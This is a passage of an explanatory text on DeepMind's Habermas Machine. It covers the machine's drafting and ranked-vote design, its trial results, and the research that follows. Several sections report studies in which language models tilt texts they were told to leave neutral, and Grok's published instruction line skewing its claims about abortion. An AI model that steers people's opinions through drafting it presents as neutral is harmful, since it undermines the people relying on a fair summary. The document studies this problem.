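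## How does the Habermas Machine work, and what did its trials find?

The AI facilitators in the charity study joined a conversation between people, but an AI mediator can also work without one. It collects each person's opinion privately, then drafts a group statement for everyone to accept or criticise. The best-studied example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who saw communication as the way people reach mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK and published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

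Group members never speak to one another, and most of what they learn about each other's views comes from the machine's drafts. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" in a talk that year and accepted that it loses the emotional cues and personal bonds of a meeting.

### One question in 15 minutes

*Habermas Machine*, an internet forum explainer that draws on the paper and its supplement, describes a typical session in which five people consider a two-sided question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

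1. Each person privately rates how far they agree with one side, and writes an opinion of three to ten sentences.
2. A language model, the generative model, reads the question and the five opinions and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. A second language model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts. It works from the question, that person's written opinion and one draft at a time.
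4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and runs a simulated election, which one draft wins.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winning drafts. The five people rank these four themselves, and a real election picks the group statement.
6. Each person writes a critique of that statement. The generative model uses the critiques, the opinions and the statement to write revised drafts, and the group ranks a new set.
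7. Each person says whether they prefer the original statement or the revised one, and rates their agreement with the two sides again.

With these numbers, the model writes 64 drafts before the first real vote, and the participants see four of them. The other 60 are discarded based on predictions of what people would think. The operator can change the number of drafts. Tessler and colleagues give 32 per election as an example in their 2026 essay.

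In one session, on compulsory voting, the winning statement acknowledged the benefits of making people vote but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government spend money on raising turnout without coercion, which none of the five participants had suggested. By the end, four of the five opposed fining people who don't vote, while the fifth still disagreed. The researchers had mixed drafts from four versions of the system in this session to compare the versions, and the revised statement that won came from a version with no simulated election.

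### A worked election

Suppose the generative model has written three drafts about the voting age. Draft A would keep it at 18, draft B would lower it to 16 for all elections, and draft C would lower it to 16 for local elections only. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A (keep 18) | C | B |
| 2 | B (16 for all elections) | C | A |
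| 1 | C (16 for local elections) | A | B |

Draft C has the fewest first places, so it would come last if each person voted for one draft. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the options on ranked ballots two at a time. The two people who like B best and the one who likes C best all prefer C to A. Three people also prefer C to B, so C beats each rival by 3 to 2 and wins.

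If the generative model never drafts C, the same five people have only A and B to choose from. Three of them prefer A, so the group statement says that the voting age should stay at 18. Nobody has changed their mind, and every ballot has counted equally, but the group has gone from a compromise to the status quo because C was missing from the drafts. A member could still propose C in her critique, which gives the machine another chance to write it, but only if she thinks of it.

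The risk depends on how often the model would write something like C. If each draft had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, 16 drafts would all miss it 44 percent of the time and 64 drafts about 4 percent of the time. But drafts from one model are not really independent. If the model tends not to produce a certain kind of compromise, asking it for more drafts will not help much. The 2024 system had no mechanism for producing a varied set, according to Tessler and colleagues. It only blocked exact duplicates.

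A wrong prediction can have the same effect as a missing draft. If the reward model wrongly predicted that the fifth person would rank A above C, A would beat both its rivals by 3 to 2, and C would lose before anyone had seen it. The real vote among the four surviving drafts corrects mistakes only when the better draft is among them.

Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of nine, four people rank the drafts X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4, so the victories form a loop. The Schulze method resolves the loop by comparing chains of victories. A victory's strength is the number of votes for the winner, and a chain is as strong as its weakest victory. X beats Z by way of Y with a strength of 6, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of only 5. X also beats Y directly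 with a strength of 6, while Y can reach X only through Z, with a strength of 5, so X wins.

The explainer gives two reasons for choosing this method. Voters can't easily exploit it by ranking the options dishonestly, and adding a near copy of an option does not change the result. The second property matters here because a language model that answers the same prompt 16 times will often write almost the same thing twice. Suppose the voting-age example also included a near copy of A, and the two people who like A best split between A and the copy. If only first choices counted, B would win with two votes, while A, its copy and C would have one each. Under the Schulze method, C still beats every rival by 3 to 2.

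### Where the questions came from

The machine grew out of an earlier system from the same laboratory. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to write statements that a group of three to five people would support. They used a language model to write most of the thousands of questions this required.

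The researchers began with 152 questions they had written themselves, mostly in the form "Should we...?" or "Should the government...?", on topics of debate in the UK. They showed ten of these at a time to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and asked it for a new one each time. This produced 3,500 questions. The researchers checked these by hand and removed any they thought likely to draw extremist views or discriminatory language, which left 2,922. They sorted the remaining questions into 110 topics and set aside 302 questions on topics that the model would never see in training.

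The vetting removed about one question in six. That was sensible in a study that showed strangers' opinions to paid volunteers, but it means the results come from a list without the most inflammatory subjects. Even on the remaining questions, the whole group started on the same side in about half of the discussions in the main tests. The researchers chose the questions without input from the participants, so each question worked as a remit in the sense used earlier. Someone who thought the real issue lay elsewhere could write that in her opinion, but the session would still end with her position for or against.

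### How the two models learned their jobs

The developers built both parts of the machine by fine-tuning versions of Chinchilla, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. For the 2022 version, 1,524 people supplied the training data. Members of each group wrote their opinions, the model wrote candidate statements, and every member rated each statement from 1 to 7 for quality and for agreement.

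The developers trained the generative model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They ignored agreement ratings at this stage so that the model would keep producing statements with a range of positions, and used them instead to train the reward model. After one round, they collected new statements from the improved model and repeated the process.

Tessler and colleagues trained the 2024 machine, described in *Science*, in three rounds, each with new participants. In each round they used about 5,000 examples for the generative model, keeping statements with an average quality rating above 5. The 2,110 training participants came from an online recruitment platform, and few were over 65. The developers also changed the reward model's training data. Participants now ranked four statements, and the developers split each ranking into six pairs, such as "she preferred statement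 1 to statement 3".

The reward model gives each statement a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one statement to the other. If the scores are *s* and *t*, the chance that the person prefers the first is e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*t*), a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give 50 percent, and scores of 2 and 1 give 73 percent. Training adjusts the model to fit these percentages to the choices people made.

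The reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, one-fiftieth as many as the generative model. It still predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024 that had not been trained for this task. The forum explainer points out that one of the two methods the researchers used to get rankings from Gemini was odd, which may explain part of the gap. Much stronger general models now exist, and little can be inferred from this result about how they would compare.

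### Averages or ballots

The 2022 system predicted how strongly each person would agree with a statement, then combined the five scores with a formula from welfare economics rather than holding an election. The formula's setting α controls how much weight goes to the least satisfied people. When α is zero, the result is the plain average, and as α grows towards infinity, the result approaches the score of the person who agrees least.

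Suppose four people would give a statement 7 out of 7 and a fifth would give it 1, while all five would give a rival statement 5. The first statement wins on average rating, 5.8 to 5, but the rival wins 5 to 1 if only the least satisfied person counts. The choice of α therefore decides whether four strong supporters can outweigh one opponent. But when Bakker and colleagues compared settings of α on real groups, they found no reliable difference in the average rating or the least satisfied member's rating. They suggest that statements chosen by the plain average already took minority views into account.

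According to Tessler and colleagues, one reason to prefer elections is that averaging assumes one person's 6 means the same as another's and rewards people who exaggerate how much they like or hate an option. Rankings avoid both problems because they record only the order of people's preferences, but they lose useful information about strength. In the example above, four of the five would rank the first statement higher, so it would win the election by 4 to 1 however much the fifth person disliked it. An election therefore protects a lone dissenter no better than averaging does. The essay notes that an operator could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight.

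### Does the machine use what people write?

A model could get high ratings by writing pleasant statements that almost anyone would accept, without using the group's opinions. Bakker and colleagues tested for this by secretly leaving out one or two members' opinions when they generated some of the statements. Excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than included members did (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Ratings of quality hardly differed. The statements therefore depended on what members had written, though a gap of about half a point suggests that much of their appeal was general.

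The researchers picked one of the paper's examples at random from statements based on three opinions on a divisive question. The question was whether to lower speed limits. One person thought the limits were mainly fine. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted lower ones in built-up areas and better enforcement. The third wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and deaths. The model's statement called the present limits appropriate, then asked for stricter enforcement near places such as schools and more education about the effects of driving too fast, including on fuel and pollution. It drew on all three opinions but left out the request for at least some lower limits, which two of the three people had made.

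In the 2022 tests, participants strongly preferred the full system's statements to those of the same model without fine-tuning. They also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion by another member of their group 65 percent of the time. On questions that divided the group, at least one statement had some agreement from every member in 41 percent of discussions. These are good results, but the comparison with other members' opinions was a weak test, because those members had written to express their own views, not to speak for the group.

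The evidence is mixed on which part of the machine contributes most. In 2022, fine-tuning the generative model improved agreement about three times as much as adding the selection step. In the 2024 system, according to Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most. The later reward model learned from direct rankings, which may explain the change. If the later result is right, the machine's success depends more on accurately predicting what each person will accept than on good drafting.

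### The comparison with human mediators

The 2024 trials included a fairer comparison, between the machine and a human mediator. Data Phoenix's newsletter article *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* describes groups of six in which one member acted as the mediator. The mediator and the machine each wrote a group statement based on the other five members' opinions. The researchers offered the mediators a bonus.

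Across 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. If every group had five members, the average size, and they chose independently, a majority would favour the machine in about 61 percent of groups. Participants also rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased.

An organiser can draw only limited conclusions from this comparison, for three reasons. The human mediators were ordinary participants without professional training, so the trial does not show how the machine would do against experienced drafters such as the judge and staff who wrote the Irish ballots. The comparison also covered only first statements, so the mediators could not revise their drafts after hearing objections, as a professional normally would. The machine's texts were also longer, which gave them room to mention more people's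 points, and readers may take length as a sign of care. Setting the same word limit for both would have shown how much of the preference came from length.

People outside the groups also rated the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and perceived fairness, so its advantage did not depend only on readers seeing their own opinions in the text. But a longer text or more polished style could have impressed these outsiders as easily as participants and raised their marks for everything else. Bakker and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2022, writing that they did not know exactly why people preferred their model's statements and that quality and agreement might be hard to separate.

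The machine has a much clearer advantage in speed, writing a statement in seconds while a human mediator needs several minutes. Revision also seems to help, since participants endorsed the machine's revised statements more than its first ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the extra time and effort people had put in by then.

### Did people change their minds?

The researchers also asked people their position on the original question before and after the session. Group agreement rose by about eight percentage points. In one cohort, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent, a net gain equal to about one in five of the groups that began divided. That is a substantial change for 15 minutes, but more than six in ten groups were still divided afterward.

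People who only read each other's opinions, without any mediation, did not converge, although some movement would have been unsurprising after Baccaro's results in Geneva. This rules out some simple explanations for the mediated groups' convergence, such as people moving towards the middle whenever they are asked the same question twice, or because they learn what a few strangers think. But the mediated groups also had much more to do. They ranked statements, wrote critiques and chose between versions, any of which could have made them think harder about the question. Someone who has just accepted a joint text may also feel that she should answer the next question consistently with it.

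Members of groups that preferred the human mediator's statement converged about as much as members of groups that preferred the machine's. Working towards a shared text therefore seems to have changed people's minds, whoever wrote it. The machine's edge in the 56 percent result was in how much people liked the statement, and it did not lead to a larger change in their views.

At the 2025 talk, a political scientist asked about subjects as polarised as Brexit. Tessler replied that the shifts in opinion were small but significant and that entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected. This fits the New Haven experiment, where discussion had less effect on the familiar airport question.

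### How much weight the minority got

A statement that most members like could still leave out the minority's views. To check, the researchers converted every opinion and statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They used these to estimate how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

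In a divided group of five, the minority is either one person (20 percent) or two (40 percent). A weight of 0.29 would be exactly proportional if 55 percent of such groups had one dissenter and 45 percent had two. The 2026 essay describes the first statements as roughly proportional and says that the machine gave minorities more than their share after the critiques. The likely reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about it, so the critiques contain more of the minority's objections than the original opinions did.

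An embedding measures a text's topic and roughly which side it leans towards, but not whether a minority got anything it wanted. The speed-limit statement from 2022 would probably score well for including the third participant because it mentioned fuel and pollution, yet it turned her demand for lower limits into a call for education.

People's own positions moved in the opposite direction to the statements. After the discussion, groups had shifted towards the side that most members already favoured. Random changes of mind would tend to move a group towards the minority. In a group split four to one, if each person had a 10 percent chance of switching sides, an average of 0.4 people would leave the majority and 0.1 would leave the minority. For the majority to grow in such a group, dissenters would have to switch at more than four times the rate of majority members.

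The two findings are compatible. A dissenter who sees her objection in the group's text may find the rest easier to accept. She may also have learned from the drafts that most of the group disagreed with her and given way for that reason alone. The second explanation is closer to conformity than to reasoning, but the embeddings cannot distinguish it from the first. The researchers also tested whether the machine's statements pushed people in a political direction, which is a separate question from whether groups move toward their own majority.

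### A virtual assembly without evidence

Most participants in these trials came from an online platform, which attracts people who like doing surveys. To test whether the results held for a more representative group, the researchers ran what they called a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which selects members for citizens' assemblies by lottery, recruited 200 people to match the UK population. They considered nine questions in small groups, with the machine mediating as before.

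The main findings held up. The group as a whole also shifted its position on five of the nine questions. With nine tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so most of the five shifts are probably real. Opinion may have shifted on the other four questions as well. If 15 percent of the 200 people switched sides on a question, in either direction, a net shift of less than about five points would have been hard to distinguish from chance, even before allowing for group members' influence on one another.

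This was an assembly only in a loose sense, because members heard no experts, read no briefing and had no face-to-face discussion. The shifts on five questions therefore came from the members' own opinions and from how the machine processed them.

The virtual assembly changed opinions with hardly any new facts, whereas in the Tanzanian gas poll the video alone changed no policy opinions. A critic could say that the assembly's members moved towards each other without learning anything about the issue. A supporter could reply that they learned the reasons of people unlike themselves, which is part of what deliberation is for. The trial cannot settle this, because it did not compare the same questions with and without a briefing. Giving half the groups a balanced briefing would be an easy way to test whether informed people converge on the same answers.

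### Beyond five people

The human mediators in the trial had five opinions to read. One person could not mediate among a thousand in any reasonable time, and Tessler and colleagues see the machine's real promise in groups of that size. Reading the opinions is becoming less of an obstacle, because the amount of text that leading language models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Writing a worthwhile statement from them may be harder. The essay warns that a system aiming for wide approval in a large group could produce short, bland statements, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions was accurate or included invented ones.

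A larger group also doesn't reduce the work for each member. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that in AI mediation generally, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention sets the limit. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which is very different from citizens forming a view together.

Tessler and colleagues prefer to build large agreements out of small ones. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, then among the ten clusters. Anyone could read the statements at each level, which would make errors easier to trace than in a single summary.

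The layers have a drawback that the essay does not discuss. If each statement followed the majority below it, six people could decide a table's statement, six tables a cluster's, and six clusters the final text, so in the worst case 216 people out of 1,000 would determine the outcome. The machine gives minorities some weight at every stage, so real statements would be less lopsided. Seating people at random would also make the worst case extremely unlikely. But grouping the tables by neighbourhood or age, so that people who tend to think alike sit together, would bring the result closer to it.

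## Does AI drafting tilt a group's conclusions?

People who use the Habermas Machine vote only on texts written by a language model. If the model leans towards one side of an issue, its drafts could carry that lean into the group statement, and members might then adjust their opinions to fit. In the UK trials, opinion shifted on several questions although members had heard no new evidence, which raises the question of whether the drafting caused some of the shift. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues report that they checked whether bias in the machine's statements affected participants' beliefs and found "no statistical relationship".

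### How much the null result rules out

To check for a tilt, researchers first have to measure which way a text leans. One method is to place each person's opinion and the group statement on a scale from full disagreement to full agreement with a proposal, such as lowering the voting age. If five people's opinions average out in the middle of the scale and their group statement sits slightly on the "agree" side, the drafting has added a lean. Researchers can then count how many statements lean each way and see whether groups whose statements leaned towards agreement moved further in that direction than the others.

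Finding no relationship makes a large effect unlikely, but a modest one could easily go undetected. With 100 groups, a test at the usual 5 percent threshold would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time. Thousands of participants help less than they seem to, because each group receives only one final statement.

As the sessions went on, the statements gave minorities more weight while members' own positions moved towards the majority. If the wording pulled members slightly towards the minority, the two shifts could cancel out, which could also have hidden the wording's effect unless the analysis separated them.

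Comparing groups also can't detect a lean that they all received equally. If every statement on the voting age tilted towards yes by the same amount, the tilt would create no difference between groups, the same problem that arose with the discussion leaders in São Tomé. Comparing different questions avoids this problem, but people may have better reasons to change their minds on some questions than on others.

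A scale of agreement also measures only which side a text takes and how strongly. In the session on compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed spending public money on turnout, an idea that none of the five participants had raised. Removing that proposal would barely change the score, since the statement would still mostly oppose compulsion. The score would also change little if the model left out an argument or moved one from the first line to the last.

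To measure how a slant in the drafts affects a group's conclusions, researchers would have to introduce one deliberately. They could collect five opinions per group as usual, then randomly assign half the groups to receive drafts from a model instructed to lean towards yes and the other half drafts from a model instructed to lean towards no. Any average difference between the two halves' final opinions would come from the drafting. The published trials don't measure this, because they compared the machine with human mediators and with people who only read each other's opinions.

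### The nearest experiments

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which individuals who wrote with the help of an opinionated model expressed opinions closer to the model's without realizing it. A group member who critiques an AI draft is in a similar position, because both start from the model's words.

Talking with a model can also change people's opinions. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading language models and found that the models substantially influenced them. They used opinion changes from four earlier deliberative polls as a benchmark for acceptable influence. That is a sensible starting point, although opinion changes in deliberative polls may partly result from the briefing or the choice of experts.

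*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial, points the other way. One person in a divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. The person with the assistant could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. A member of a Habermas Machine group has less control, because she can criticise a draft but the group's ranking determines whether her correction is kept.

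None of these experiments tested a text written for a whole group. Together they suggest that AI drafting can influence people when the model leans clearly toward one view, but that help with wording does not necessarily do so.

### Editing that changes the opinion

A language model may tilt a text even when it is told not to. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to turn people's arguments into social media posts and to improve posts that people had already written, on 13 contested topics including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. For both tasks, they told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

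The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers trained on human-labelled texts, and subtracted the original's score from the new version's. All the models pushed texts in a consistent direction on most topics. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, for instance, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Simply making posts more forceful would not produce this pattern, because supporters' posts would move up, opponents' posts would move down, and the average change would be close to zero. The researchers counted only posts that stayed on the writer's side, since people would be unlikely to publish a version that contradicted them, so the changes were in how strongly posts took a side.

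The topics for that task included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and Gemma made posts about each of them more favourable. At least part of the tilt therefore probably comes from a tendency towards warm wording rather than from a political position. That tendency could still affect a deliberation, because many of the Habermas Machine's questions are about whether the country should do something. A model that writes more warmly about whatever a question names would favour the proposal over the status quo.

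A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it will edit, with a correlation of 0.41 across models and topics. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked directly but made people's posts more hostile to it. Adding a conservative viewpoint to the operator's instructions weakened the tilt in favour of abortion, and more conservative versions reversed it.

These results come from posts by single authors, and most of the models were fairly small. Reconciling five opinions is a different task. The Habermas Machine's simulated election might discard a tilted draft that members would dislike, but it would be less likely to discard a slightly tilted one that everyone found pleasant to read.

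### Small tilts over repeated exchanges

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people keep reading each other's opinions through an AI system. In their model, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of her starting opinion and the opinions that others appear to hold. The weight on her starting opinion, λ, measures how stubborn she is. The AI system pulls each of the others' apparent opinions part of the way towards a fixed point.

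Suppose a group's average opinion is 0.5, everyone has equal influence, and the AI pulls every message a tenth of the way towards 0.7. This raises the average message by 0.02. If λ is 0.3, the group's average rises to 0.514 after one exchange and 0.523 after two, and eventually settles at 0.538. The final shift is nearly twice the initial tilt of 0.02 because people pass on opinions that the AI has already moved, and the AI moves them again. If people are less stubborn, with a λ of 0.1, the average settles at about 0.595, a shift of nearly five times the initial tilt.

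The researchers then simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users in which 60 percent used Gemma to edit their posts on abortion. The average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt, with the largest shifts when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. The figure depends on whether real people update their opinions as the model assumes.

A Habermas Machine session has only two rounds of drafting, so a tilt has little time to build up. The proposal to mediate among 1,000 people in layers could be more vulnerable to tilt, because the model would draft at three levels. If each layer moved the text a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.7, a starting point of 0.5 would become 0.52, then 0.538, then about 0.554. Critiques from members at each layer might reduce the tilt, but a member of one table would have trouble telling a tilt in the final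 text from a real difference between her table and the others.

### Whose opinions go missing

A summary can also mislead by leaving people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests 18 language models for this problem. The researchers collected 300 opinions from Americans on each of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, and had the models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their opinions and rated how well summaries reflected them. The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small judge model, which then scored every summary from 0 to 1 against every opinion.

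To find minority opinions, they looked for texts whose meaning was far from that of similar texts. These opinions scored on average 0.036 lower for representation than the rest, and the gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040. For opinions picked at random, the gap was 0.001. The first gap is about 34 times the second, mainly because the second is close to zero. A gap of 0.036 is equivalent to about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale that people used for their ratings.

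The researchers also asked 1,000 people about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives, and asked them all whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who thought so were also less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The groups picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 percent.

Neither method identifies the losing side of a vote. On tariffs, the researchers searched for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and neutral people. A summary could omit some of the opinions they found without losing much, such as that of a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. Others might be worth hearing, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. The result doesn't contradict the finding that the Habermas Machine's statements gave the smaller side at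 least its share, because a statement can treat both sides fairly and still omit the least common reasons on each.

The judge's scores are also only moderately reliable, correlating at about 0.5 with people's own ratings of how well a summary represented them. The judge may be least accurate on rare opinions, since it had few similar examples to learn from. Even so, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who argue in *Position* that language models should help large numbers of people deliberate, concede that minority views are hard to preserve because they are often scarce in both the training data and the models' summaries.

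The order in which a model reads the opinions might matter too, but the evidence is mixed. The introduction to the 18-model comparison lists order among the sources of bias, but its tests of two of the models on up to 1,000 comments showed no consistent effect. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) did find an effect. When five models summarised debates in the European Parliament, they systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and represented left-of-centre parties better than others, mainly because they omitted fewer of those parties' speeches.

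The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Many of the 1,000 comments repeated one another, so a model could skip one and still cover its point. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether a summary credited each speaker with what she had said, so a skipped speech counted as a loss even if someone else had made the same argument. Instructing the model to give all speakers equal attention did not help. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced the effect of speaking order, but the gaps between parties and languages remained. The layered approach that Tessler and colleagues propose might therefore reduce omissions related to speaking order, though it also gives a tilt more chances to build up.

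The Habermas Machine works from only five short opinions, so it is less likely to overlook someone because of her place in the list. But Tessler and colleagues warn that its reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people from groups that were scarce in the training data, people who write in non-standard English, and people who struggle to explain their views. The simulated election would then get their ballots wrong more often than other people's. Participants can also try to manipulate a drafting model, and Tessler and colleagues call for research into defences.

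### Is endorsement the right goal?

The Habermas Machine selects the draft it predicts members will rank highest. Several critics object to this goal, whether or not the drafts are biased. Volpe (2025), as summarised in Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), points out that Habermas did not want deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. On Volpe's reading, people need some shared ground before they can reason together, and a process designed to produce agreement may take away their freedom to work out their views in discussion. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that the choices of goal, training data and voting rule each build in an opinion about what deliberation is for. The machine's voting rule, for example, ignores how strongly anyone dislikes a statement.

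In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy and ethics of technology, argues that when people sit in separate pods and talk only to a machine, they lose the friction through which they learn what their opponents care about. He also criticises the trials for not measuring whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Without those measurements, he writes, nobody can tell whether the machine resolved a disagreement or only found wording that hid it.

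A milder criticism appeared in the same issue of *Science* as the trials. In *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik argue that anyone who wants to protect democracy should pay as much attention to institutions, voting rules and what elites do as to ordinary citizens, according to a passage quoted by the science writer Philip Ball. In their view, changing citizens' opinions, however well, leaves out much of what keeps a democracy working, but they don't object to endorsement as a goal.

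Tessler and colleagues reply to some of this in the 2026 essay. They use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the sake of a conversation, which need not be their deepest beliefs. A group statement could even record that members agree on one point and disagree on another. They also describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, not policies.

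They accept that the format loses the personal bonds of a meeting, but think people may be more honest when no other member can judge them. They think experiments should test whether a good proposal needs those bonds. They also point out that a face-to-face meeting excludes almost everyone a decision will affect, while a digital process could include far more of them. In surveys after the trials, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they had learned about other views, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a position.

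The surveys are weak evidence against a tilt, because people can report only the pressure they notice. The reply that statements are only proposals is better, but it depends on members having real alternatives, and when they reject a statement, the model decides what they see instead. The essay also suggests that an AI mediator could propose action plans, perhaps even provocative ones, that no participant had thought of. That might help a stuck group, but it would give the drafter some control over the agenda. *Toward building deliberative digital media* similarly warns that simply showing people an AI-written consensus statement may amount to "leading the witness".

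The critics' objection also applies to human drafting. A citizens' assembly that needs 75 or 80 percent support for a recommendation gives its drafters a reason to choose words that most members will accept. But assembly members have usually argued with one another before drafting starts, so they know which disagreements the text smooths over, while members of a Habermas Machine group have to infer them from the drafts. High endorsement is therefore weaker evidence of good reasoning in a machine-mediated group, though the statement may still be a fair account of what members would accept.

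Participants saw the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators, and Sætra worries that people who think a text is neutral will examine it less closely. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested in *Science* in 2025 that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Researchers could test whether people trust a statement more when they think a machine wrote it by showing them identical statements and randomly labelling each as written by a person or a machine.

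### One line in Grok's instructions

The social network X has an "Explain this post" feature that uses the language model Grok to add context to other people's posts. Readers might assume this context is neutral. X publishes the model's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature and test it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They ran each post through it five times and got three one-sentence claims per run, or 1,170 in total. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

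For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims were supportive and 4 percent were opposed. After allowing for repeated runs on the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 38 points. It was also 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one.

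The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers removed each in turn. One was for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Adding that line to the other three widened the gap in support by 20 points, and without it neither gap was statistically significant. None of the other three significantly increased both gaps. The line does not mention abortion, so a reader of the instructions might not have predicted its effect on that topic.

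The audit covers one topic and 78 posts, and it relies on another model to judge which side each claim supports, not whether the claim is true. Still, the effect of the guideline is large, and the researchers isolated it by changing one line at a time. When Gemma polished posts on abortion, it had tilted them in the opposite direction until the researchers gave it a sufficiently conservative viewpoint. An organiser would therefore have to test a drafting model on the actual topic, with the actual instructions, to find out which way its statements lean.

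## What if the model's developer also runs the deliberation?

A company that asks the public how its own chatbot should behave has less reason to test the drafting model for bias than an organiser with no stake in the answer, because a bias towards the company's preferred answer would suit it.

Several AI developers now hold consultations of this kind. A developer could choose the question, write the briefing, supply the AI mediator, interpret the result and turn it into training data for its next model, all while profiting from the product. If the question is whether a chatbot should remember past conversations, the company would prefer a yes, because memory makes the product more useful, gives the company more data and makes users less likely to switch to a rival. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest, because the people making dozens of small judgements about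 wording and procedure work for a company that prefers one answer.

Governments have the same conflict of interest. Edmonton, for example, asked residents about a carbon goal that its council had already adopted. But a council doesn't build the moderator, and residents can vote the council out, whereas users who dislike a chatbot's rules can only stop using the chatbot.

### How a five-point shift could feed on itself

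The numbers in this example are invented. A developer asks 1,000 people whether its chatbot should remember past conversations by default. After an even-handed process, 470 would say yes. But the developer's own model drafts the group statements, which emphasize convenience slightly more than privacy. This persuades 50 of the 530 opponents, fewer than one in ten, and raises support from 47 to 52 percent. The developer can then report that a majority wants memory switched on, and it writes this into the rules for its next model.

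That model may then draft the statements in the next round. Whether the tilt grows depends on how the developer uses the result. Suppose 47 percent of the public would support memory without the mediator, and the mediator moves a group's support a quarter of the way from there towards the model's own position, on a scale from 0 (always argues against memory) to 100 (always argues for it). A model at 67 would produce the first result, 52 percent, since a quarter of the 20-point gap is five points.

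If the developer trains the next model to reflect what people said, the model's position becomes 52 and a new sample of the public ends at about 48 percent support, so most of the tilt is gone. If the developer instead treats the majority view as a rule, and the new model argues for it wholeheartedly, the position becomes 100 and the new sample ends at about 60 percent. With a neutral mediator in the first round, support would have stayed at 47 percent, the rule would have been against memory, and the next sample would have ended at about 35 percent. The same public could therefore appear to favour memory by 60 to 40 or oppose it by 65 to 35, depending on the first-round mediator, and either result would seem to confirm the earlier decision.

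The example assumes that a model argues for the rules it follows. Nobody has tested this, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a rough relationship between the opinions models state and the way they edit. People who use the chatbot between rounds may also get used to how it behaves, which would change the 47 percent itself.

No developer is known to have used its own AI to mediate a public deliberation about how its models should behave. Google DeepMind built the mediator in the Habermas Machine trials, but the questions were about UK public policy. OpenAI has come closest, by using its own models to interpret what the public said about its rules.

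### Who controlled each step

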